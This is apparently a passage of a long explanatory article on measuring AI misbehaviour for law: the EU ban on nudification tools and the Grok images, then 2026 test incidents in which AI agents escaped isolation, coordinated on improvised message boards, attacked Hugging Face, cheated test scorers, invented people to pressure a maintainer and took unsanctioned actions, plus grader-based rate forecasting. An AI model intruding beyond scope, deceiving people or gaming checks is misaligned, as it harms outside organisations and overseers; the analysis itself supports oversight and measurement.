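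Many people who misuse these tools fall outside the rule because, as William Fry points out, the Act exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. National criminal law governs cases such as a man using AI at home to undress a colleague in a photograph.

### Three test cases

Suppose a general image service has good filters, and one in a million deliberate attempts gets through. A user would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of success, which would take eight days at one attempt a second. The outcome is foreseeable, since a provider that receives ten million such attempts a day can expect about ten images a day. But a user can't practically reproduce it, so the provider is probably not in breach. An authority could reply that a service which yields ten images every day is reproducing the outcome, whoever receives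 them. That argument is weaker, because the article refers to what the system's design makes reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification", and those words suggest someone trying to obtain the material.

The answer changes if "one in a million" refers to all traffic. As with the chlorine recipe, the same figure could then mean that 1% of deliberate attempts succeed. At that rate, a user would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries, and the provider would have to defend its safeguards.

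In another case, one prompt works every time. This outcome is reproducible on any reading, though its overall rate may still be tiny. If one run in 100 million uses the prompt, the rate is a hundredth of the rate in the first case, yet the provider is in much greater legal danger. Whether it is in breach depends on how foreseeable the prompt was. A provider should expect users to replace "naked" with "wearing nothing". It has a better defence if the prompt is a meaningless string of characters found by a long computer search, at least until the string appears on a public forum, after which the provider should expect people to use it.

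The law is strictest when a provider leaves a known failure uncorrected. Safeguards must include the ability to correct observed or reported misuse, and once a provider knows about a failure, it can no longer call it unforeseeable. If the failure is also reproducible, leaving it in place is very likely a breach, even if the original safeguards were excellent. The text sets no deadline, so an authority would have to decide how much time was reasonable. A web service might update a filter within hours, but the provider of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't fix the copies people already have, even if it publishes a repaired version. Under Recital 12, authorities should take the release strategy into account when they judge whether a correction is reasonable.

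It is harder to say what a provider must do about a report of a truly isolated image. The duty to correct belongs to the same test as reproducibility, so on a strict reading a provider may ignore an outcome that nobody can obtain again. Ignoring it without checking would be unwise, because a single report may be the first sign of a prompt that reliably produces such images. A provider that keeps the prompt and the seed can check whether the image recurs. One that keeps no records may have trouble showing that its safeguards allow it to correct anything, which reduces the incentive an act rule creates not to investigate.

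National authorities and courts will have to decide such cases with help from the European Commission. The Commission published draft guidelines on how the ban applies on the day it took effect and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The draft complements the guidelines on the older prohibitions, which the Commission describes as non-binding because authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice. If the Commission settled on a number of attempts or a tolerated failure rate, a court could still choose another.

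The Commission notes that people who appear in the images can also bring cases, either by complaining to an authority or by going directly to court. A claimant will often have one picture and not know which prompt produced it. The picture proves the harm, but proving that the outcome was reproducible will usually require access to the system or the provider's logs.

### Counting the Grok images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, is built into his social network X. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* reports that Grok gained new picture-editing features in late December 2025, and users began to create and share sexualised deepfakes of women and girls directly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January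 2026, or roughly 190 a minute.

The Hungarian news site 444, which reports the estimate, gives neither the sample size nor a margin of error. The usual method is to classify each picture in a random sample and multiply the share that are sexualised by the total number of pictures the system made.

Sampling error is often the smallest source of error in such estimates. If a random sample of 1,000 from a hypothetical five million pictures contains 600 sexualised ones, the estimate is three million, with a 95% interval of about 2.85 to 3.15 million. If the total is wrong by 20%, the estimate is also wrong by 20%, and a larger sample won't correct it. A non-random sample, such as one containing only posts that attracted attention, can produce an even larger error.

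Classification errors matter most for rare categories. Suppose 0.5% of the images show something illegal, and a reviewer finds all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The reviewer will report about 1.5%, three times the true share. The same error rates would hardly change the estimate for a category that covers more than half the images. A count of "sexualised" images can therefore be fairly accurate while a count of illegal ones from the same sample is badly wrong.

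The two categories also differ in law. A realistic picture of a woman in a bikini may be sexualised and humiliating, but the new ban doesn't cover it if it shows no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Calling an image "sexualised" also doesn't establish that the person in it is real and identifiable, or that they did not consent. *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), an article in the French magazine Entrevue, says Grok helped generate "millions of non-consensual sexually explicit images", which is a stronger claim than an estimate of three million sexualised images can support.

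Calculating a behaviour rate requires the total number of pictures Grok made, as well as the count of three million sexualised ones. If Grok made ten million pictures in those eleven days, 30% were sexualised, and if it made a billion, 0.3% were. A rate of one in a million would require a total of three trillion pictures. The exact figure hardly matters for a legal test based on reproducibility. Even if only one in a hundred of the three million images met the definition in the ban, that would be about 2,700 a day, or nearly two a minute, so users could clearly get the result again.

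The ban did not apply at the time. If it had, the provider would have breached it by offering a system without adequate safeguards. The number of images, whether three million or 30,000, would have been evidence of that failure and its seriousness, not a count of breaches. An act rule, under which each image would be a breach, would have required a much more careful count.

Authorities need better measurements once a provider responds. According to the news site 444, X announced restrictions in January 2026. To judge whether such restrictions "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material, an authority would have to test the system before and after the change with the same set of prompts, including rewordings that users invented after the change, and apply the same definitions to both versions. Comparing the number of images before and after isn't enough, because if the number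 falls by 90% only because 90% of the users lost interest, the system is as easy to misuse as before.

Tech Policy Press reports that investigations into X opened almost immediately under two EU laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and data protection law. Both have a different focus from the new ban. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, while data protection law covers how companies handle personal data, including photographs.

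Under the amended AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems embedded in very large platforms, so it would handle a new case about Grok on X. Under Recital 32, the starting point is the platform's own risk assessment, mitigating measures and audits, and authorities should take into account earlier fines for the same conduct. An investigation would therefore begin with what the company knew and did, and counting the images would help investigators test whether its documents were accurate.

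### Criticisms of the ban

Before the ban, the Commission doubted that the EU needed one. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told members of the European Parliament that existing laws, starting with the DSA, were enough to ensure a degree of compliance. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the law, replied to this kind of objection in Euronews (2026) that people saw a gap in how the law dealt with deepfakes. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member who helped to design the ban, told Entrevue that he wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

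Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The vote covered a package of changes to the AI Act, so it doesn't measure support for the ban alone. By December, Virkkunen had come to think that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough".

The Grok episode supports her later view, because the DSA was already in force and did not prevent the images. The new ban might not have prevented them either. An authority would have needed days or weeks to test Grok and reach a decision, and the estimate of three million images covers only eleven days. The ban can stop the abuse "at source", as McNamara says the EU is now doing in TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, only if the possible fine persuades a company to test its safeguards before launch. The maximum fine is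 €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

Another objection is that the ban interferes with free expression and the freedom to run a business. The European Union's legislators answer in recital 14 that the ban is closely tailored. It excludes consensual material, covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people in the case of intimate images, and requires general-purpose providers to take "reasonable and adequate" measures. An act rule, which a single prohibited image would breach, would be harder to defend against this objection. A provider that could never rule out producing such an image might block all nudity, including lawful art and medical images, or withdraw the tool.

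This flexibility creates uncertainty. 444 cites a warning from the law firm Taylor Wessing that the ban may cover everyday image generators if users can predictably get them to produce the banned material and protection is inadequate. A small developer can't tell from the text how many tests to run or what failure rate to aim for. A fixed number would help, but it would face the usual political objection to tolerating any failure rate and would soon be out of date as filters improve. Published test methods would be a useful compromise, since they could specify the prompts and the number of attempts without setting a tolerable number of victims.

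Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that EU law still covers too little of the problem. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. Their categories, like the Grok count, need careful reading. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were live on a site. For 22, the search found "gateway" pages that put a link to a nudification tool next to the person's biography or portrait. Another category, with 37 members, includes search results for images that may never have existed. The categories overlap, so they add up to more than 50.

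Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, as well as gateway pages, because these pages may contain no prohibited image and no AI system. They also object that EU law sets no fixed deadline for platforms to remove the images, whereas new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom require removal within 48 hours. A removal deadline would limit how long an image circulates, but it would not oblige anyone to repair the system that made it. That would require a separate deadline for the duty to correct misuse.

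Dedicated nudification sites raise no difficult question about rates, because they are built to make the prohibited images. Research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, cited by 444, found that 181 such sites drew an average of more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The ban is hard to enforce against them, because many of the sites that host this material are small and offshore, and fines have little effect on operators nobody can identify. The law professor Philipp Hacker expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to force large companies, at least, to think more about protection.

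The Commission has started with the services that lead users to nudification apps. On 2 December it asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the apps from spreading. These requests fall under the DSA. tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* explains that a request is not a finding that a company broke the law, though the answers can lead to an investigation and a fine.

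## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems

In 2026, AI models broke into outsiders' computer systems while being tested. The models were running as *agents*, meaning that each used software tools to work through a task in many steps. In the largest incident, about 700 agents joined an attack on one company. An authority could count this as one breach or 700 under an act rule, and could calculate a breach rate anywhere from about 1% to over 90% under a rate rule. The number of agents is also of little use for estimating how often such an attack would happen again, because the agents were influencing each other.

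### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and the other was a research model that the company didn't intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. From 8 July, agents got around that isolation. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They also obtained credentials for its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July.

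Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had improvised, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Roughly 700 later attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and about 5% on Sol.

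Most of the attackers were looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Around 30 to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to exploit in the required way, and agents given one of these targets searched widely for ways to cheat. All of these counts are approximate because the investigators had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, whose mistakes took time to notice.

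### What to count

The same attack gives very different numbers of breaches, depending on the unit.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Test campaigns that led to the attack | 1 |
| Outside services the agents exploited | 2, Hugging Face and one other |
| Private repositories downloaded | 4 |
| Hugging Face workers on which agents ran code | 41 |
| Agents that took part | about 700 |

If a law fined companies €1 million per breach, the fine would be €1 million using the count in the first row of the table and €700 million using the count in the last row. If a legislature writes an act rule for agents without defining what counts as one breach, a court will have to define it afterwards.

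A drawback of counting agents is that the total depends on how the work was divided. The same work would count as one breach if a single agent did it all, and as 700 if 700 agents each did a small part. Some of the 700 may have taken part only briefly. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, which suggests that much of the danger came from the agents working together.

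Counting the organisations harmed better fits the purpose of a prohibition on intrusion. On that basis, a single agent that entered 700 companies would have committed 700 breaches. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its own incidents this way. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet. A count of victims does not reflect how deep each intrusion went, but an authority can take that into account when it sets the penalty.

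A rate rule also needs a denominator. Dividing 700 attackers by the 1,200 agents on the message board gives 58%. Those 1,200 were the agents that had found the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. If it launched 20,000 to 90,000, the attackers were 0.8% to 3.5% of the total. But the 1,200 also include agents that weren't active during the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% quickly joined in.

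All three rates are correct, but none applies to ordinary customers. OpenAI claims that its production safeguards would have classified the activity as unsafe. METR thinks the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, but did not investigate this.

A safeguards rule would make most of this counting unnecessary, because it would depend on what OpenAI knew. Agents in its training runs started leaving each other messages in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then took the compromised system offline, fixed what it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents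 got out again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. An authority could therefore argue that the breach happened on 27 June or 7 July, before any of the 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face. But it would need its own evidence, because this timeline is OpenAI's account. The company's agreement with METR excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards from the investigation.

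### Why 700 agents are not 700 trials

The binomial interval for a rate assumes that runs are independent. If the 1,200 agents on the message board had acted independently, the 95% confidence interval for the attack rate among such agents, based on 700 attackers, would be 55.5% to 61.1%. That interval is far too narrow because the agents were following each other. In METR's data, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose rapidly to over 90%. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but carried on, reasoning that its task was impossible and that it had "peers doing it". If the first agent had missed the flaw, far fewer than 700 agents might have attacked.

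Statisticians correct for this with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate. For runs that come in clusters of equal size, it is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same cluster. The formula follows from the variance of a total. With independent runs, the variance of a cluster's total is the sum of *m* individual variances. Correlation adds *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each *r* times the size of one variance. The variance is therefore 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as large, and the sample is worth that many times fewer runs.

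If the message board is one cluster of 1,200 agents and *r* is 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.5), or about 2. Launching more agents would hardly increase it, because one cluster can never be equivalent to more than 1/*r* independent runs. Even a much weaker correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size, as 1,200 agents are equivalent to about ten independent runs at *r* = 0.1 and about 92 at *r* = 0.01.

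The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody could estimate the real value from a single cluster. Suppose half of all test campaigns like OpenAI's produce a breakthrough, after which 90% of the agents attack, and no agent attacks in the other half. The long-run attack rate is 45%, but any one campaign will show a rate of either about 90% or zero. The correlation in this example is 0.82, so the 1,200 agents carry about as much information as 1.2 independent runs. An observer who sees only one campaign can't distinguish this situation from one in which 90% of agents attack in every campaign.

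Correlation weakens clean records in the same way. The three million clean runs support an upper limit of one breach per million only if they are independent. If they came in 2,500 clusters of 1,200 with a correlation of 0.5, they would count as only about 5,000 independent runs, and the upper limit would be about six per 10,000. A developer that tests its agents in large groups could therefore report millions of clean runs that are only weak evidence of a low breach rate.

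Agents that never communicate can still be correlated if they share a prompt, depending on which rate the tester wants. A thousand separate runs of one prompt are independent trials of that prompt and measure its rate well, but they count as only one cluster when estimating the rate across a mix of prompts. Suppose a tester runs twelve prompts 100 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.3. The 1,200 runs then give about as much information about the mix as 39 independent runs, whereas 1,200 different prompts run once each would count as 1,200 independent runs. In OpenAI's test, the shared cause was a broken task, because the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with an impossible target.

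Separate test campaigns can be linked as well. OpenAI wiped the agents' earlier message board on 6 July by switching to a fresh system, but new agents were communicating again two days later. According to OpenAI, the agents that built the new board had been trained while the earlier one existed. An auditor who counted the June and July events as two independent observations would overestimate the evidence.

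### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

A smaller incident two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face came closer to giving a proper rate, because the total number of runs is known. *Incident Report*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, covers a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

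Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. The result looks different for each model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

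The pooled rate describes neither Mythos 5 nor Sol, and it depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. Without Mythos 5, it would fall to one in 79, or 1.3%. The pooled rate would be within a 10% limit even though Mythos 5's observed rate was twice that limit. If Mythos 5 and Sol had the same underlying rate, the chance that Sol would account for at most one of the ten runs would be about 1.7%.

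That last calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits. AISI therefore says that the 19 actions "clustered into a few connected behaviours", mostly from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. If the correlation among the 43 Mythos 5 runs was just 0.1, they provide about as much information as eight independent runs. Two events in eight runs would give an interval from 3% to 65%, which is too wide to settle the comparison with Sol.

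So AISI's incident could count as 19 breaches, ten or only a few. It is also unclear whose breaches they would be. Anthropic and OpenAI had built the models, but AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had the companies' filters switched off. If legal obligations attach to a deployment, as deVadoss proposes, the breaches would arguably be AISI's, because it chose the settings. The institute accepts part of the blame, admitting that it didn't reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough, had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and never told the agents to avoid deceiving people.

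Another incident resulted mostly from the operator's mistake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's testing partner Irregular had mistakenly given models access to the internet. The models broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional company in their exercise. This would count as a breach under an act rule that ignores intent, while a safeguards rule would place the fault in the test set-up.

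### A rate from simulated attacks

AISI ran its next test in a simulation, without real targets. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute recorded how often the model completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain, the code that other programs depend on. According to Help Net Security, Astra did so in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's filters against this kind of activity were again turned off.

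The reliability of these figures depends on the number of runs. The two percentages would fit a test with 48 runs per model, in which Astra completed 14 attacks and Sol three. The 95% intervals would then be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol. They would barely overlap, so the ranking would be fairly secure, but neither rate would be precise. With ten times as many runs, Astra's interval would narrow to about 25% to 33%.

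Astra's behaviour also shows how hard it can be to classify an act before counting it. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Someone could argue that an attack after such a reply was authorised, and excluding those runs would lower Astra's rate even though its behaviour was the same. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed some attacks on simulated internet targets, so misunderstood instructions can't explain all of its attacks.

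A different test reversed the ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a result from OpenAI in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. A regulator relying on OpenAI's test would clear Astra and condemn Sol, while one relying on AISI's would do roughly the opposite. Both tests could be right, since different conditions can provoke different behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a change dated 9 September, cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

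Even within one test, the model may behave differently if it notices that the targets are fake. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results. The model might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or hold back because it suspects that someone is watching. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, but the 29.2% figure can't be applied to real systems.

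### How authorities reacted

AISI acted on the evidence of a single run. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual traffic and traced it to one agent. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run of the evaluation. They also stopped related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. OpenAI's responders, by contrast, had let their test continue after the alert of 27 June. Stopping a test does little harm and is easy to reverse, so it makes sense to do it after one event, before anyone can estimate a rate. A breach finding needs a better basis because it comes with a penalty.

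GitHub, the platform on which the Mythos 5 agent had tried to place its code, confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service. Terms of service usually apply to individual acts, so GitHub could enforce them without knowing that agents in the other 112 runs had behaved properly.

The Australian government also had to respond to a single event. In September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files, Help Net Security reports. Opening the public files would presumably have been harmless, so the case for calling this a breach depends on the non-public ones. That case doesn't require knowing how often agents behave this way. To calculate such a rate, investigators would need to know how many other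 agents could have reached the portal but left it alone, and they would probably have to ask OpenAI for that number.

METR made the clearest request for more than the facts of one event. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it calls for outside investigators to establish whether agents would have gone further under other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. METR's own work at OpenAI covered neither question, nor whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, because the agreed scope excluded all three. AISI, which plans to have METR review its July incident, says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. A regulator that wanted to know how often the behaviour occurs would therefore have to order new tests or obtain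 the companies' logs.

By December, the British government was looking at results from repeated tests. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 of its runs that ran to the end, and Sol never completed it. Internet access was off, but a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that the prime minister received the findings before he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI.

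The 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence if that line concerns what AI systems are able to do. They put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate in that simulation above 73%, at 95% confidence. They are no evidence if the line concerns what systems do without permission, because AISI had assigned the attack on the network.

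## OpenAI's deployment simulation: measuring how often a model misbehaves

Applying a rate rule requires knowing how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. The incidents and tests of 2026 mostly couldn't show this, because they involved unusual tasks with safeguards switched off. OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates the rate before release by replaying past conversations with the new model and counting the bad replies. Its typical forecast for the GPT-5 models was off by a factor of about 1.5, but one was off by a factor of 21. These errors don't include mistakes by the grader that labels the replies, which can matter more when the behaviour is rare.

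### How the replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Software removes identifying details from recent conversations with an older model. The developer picks user messages at random, keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest, including the old reply.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
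3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, labels each reply. The share it flags is the forecast rate.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the developer compares the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hate speech and lying about web search results.

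Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team made the forecasts for the older models retrospectively.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is 15 or 6.7. It describes the largest errors as "roughly 10x larger". The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in flagged replies per 100,000.

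| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | 7.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in these deployments. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before that model's release. However, the later forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

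Confidence intervals account for chance in sampling, but not for differences between the simulation and the real service. The forecast for hate rests on about 50 flags in 200,000 replays, which gives a 95% interval of 19 to 33 per 100,000. The rate after release was 39 per 100,000. With a limit of 35, the developer would have appeared to prove compliance and then exceeded the limit within weeks.

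Ordinary safety tests are worse than the simulation at predicting rates. OpenAI's usual set consists of difficult prompts that earlier models handled badly, and GPT-5.4 failed 21% of its harassment prompts, over 300 times the rate in real traffic. Such tests can still show whether a model is better or worse than the last one, but less reliably than the simulation. For the 13 cases in which a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. No model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed any of the extremism prompts, yet the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

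Overall, the simulation did about as well as a much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed a lot, but for only 3 of the other 9. It also estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did for 6 of 9 behaviours. The team doesn't treat that result as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

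OpenAI says the lowest rate the method can measure is about one event in 200,000 messages. Rarer behaviours need other methods. At that rate, 200,000 replays have a 37% chance of missing the behaviour. If they show no instances, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 15 per million, which is three times that rate.

### When most of the flags are false

Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 runs and a grader reads a million of them. The grader catches all ten cases but also flags one in 10,000 harmless runs, which adds about 100 false flags. Only one flag in eleven is correct, and the measured rate is 11 per 100,000 instead of 1.

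The 95% interval for 110 flags in a million runs is 9 to 13 per 100,000. An accuser who counted every flag as misbehaviour could therefore appear to prove a breach of a limit of 5 per 100,000, even though the model easily meets it. As with the Grok estimate, a larger sample wouldn't correct the error. In an extreme example, OpenAI says that every flag its monitor for coding agents has raised at the highest severity level, outside synthetic tests, has been false. That level is for acts that seem to belong to a broader misaligned plan.

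Such errors wouldn't show up in the forecasting study, because the team used the same graders before and after release. If a grader adds ten false flags per 100,000 to both counts, the forecast can look accurate even though most of the flags are wrong. The published rates do put an upper limit on false flags. The self-harm grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, so it raised at most 3.7 false flags per 100,000, fewer than the grader in the example. The limit for harassment is much looser, at 63.4 per 100,000.

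Human review is the best way to remove false flags. People can read all 110 flagged transcripts, and if they judge correctly, the ten true cases remain. But this won't find the cases the grader missed. If the grader had caught only half of 20 true cases, a random check of 10,000 unflagged runs would have a 10% chance of including any of the other ten.

Testing the grader on known cases takes less work. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), staff labelled 21 real transcripts of serious misbehaviour by coding agents and ran the grading monitor ten times on each. It flagged them 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, the kind a court is most likely to argue about, it gave the serious rating only 69% of the time. The sample of 21 is also small, so even a perfect score on it would show only that the monitor catches more than about 84% of serious cases.

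A second grader helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two graders each wrongly flag one run in 10,000 independently, both will wrongly flag the same run about once in 100 million runs. But if each catches 90% of true cases, requiring both to agree lowers the share caught to 81%. The graders' mistakes may also have a common cause. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's poor score on hate came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. It also suspects that removing identifying details from conversations produced false flags for fabricated facts. A second grader with the same instructions and the same altered text could easily repeat both errors.

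If the grader's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the measured rate. Let *s* be the share of true cases the grader catches, *q* the share of harmless runs it wrongly flags, and *p* the true rate. The share of all runs it flags is then

*f* = *sp* + *q*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*f* − *q*) / (*s* − *q*).

In the example, *f* is 110 per million, *q* is 100 per million and *s* is 1, which gives the correct *p* of 10 per million. But if the authority thought *q* was 90 per million, it would calculate a *p* of 20 per million, and if it thought *q* was 110, it would calculate zero. Measuring *q* to within 10% takes about 400 false flags, and so about four million runs already known to be harmless. Even then, the number of false flags in a million runs varies by chance by about ten, which is also the number of true cases. The correction works well for common behaviours, where false flags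 are a small share of all flags, as in the count of sexualised Grok images.

The burden of proof determines which repair matters most. An accuser can rely on flags that people have confirmed, because any missed cases would only strengthen the accusation. A developer who has to prove compliance must also show how many cases the grader missed.

### Is past traffic a fair reference distribution?

Real conversations have an advantage over a test set because neither side writes the prompts, but the developer still decides which conversations to include. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from outside software and coding agents. People who plan to misuse a model may well prefer a temporary chat. If a measurement left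 out a tenth of a service's traffic, and the model misbehaved ten times as often there as in the rest, the true overall rate would be 1.9 times the measured one.

Changes in what users ask seem to be a smaller problem, at least between similar models. The team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any differences had to come from the simulation itself. These differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a mismatch between the simulation's software and the live service's, which it has since fixed. The finding about user requests is weaker evidence for a model with new abilities, because old conversations can't contain requests that nobody had reason to make at the time.

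For the typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week while one model was in service than between successive models, although changes to OpenAI's system prompts may explain part of this. A rate limit would therefore have to specify the period over which an authority averages the rate.

The simulated rate may also describe a different system from the one the law regulates. OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might violate the company's harassment policy, but it tested the model without the service's other safeguards. It expects the real rate to be lower, and it warns that the estimates sometimes have "significant biases". If the law applies to the whole deployment, the developer would have to replay the conversations with those safeguards on.

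### Tools and recognised tests

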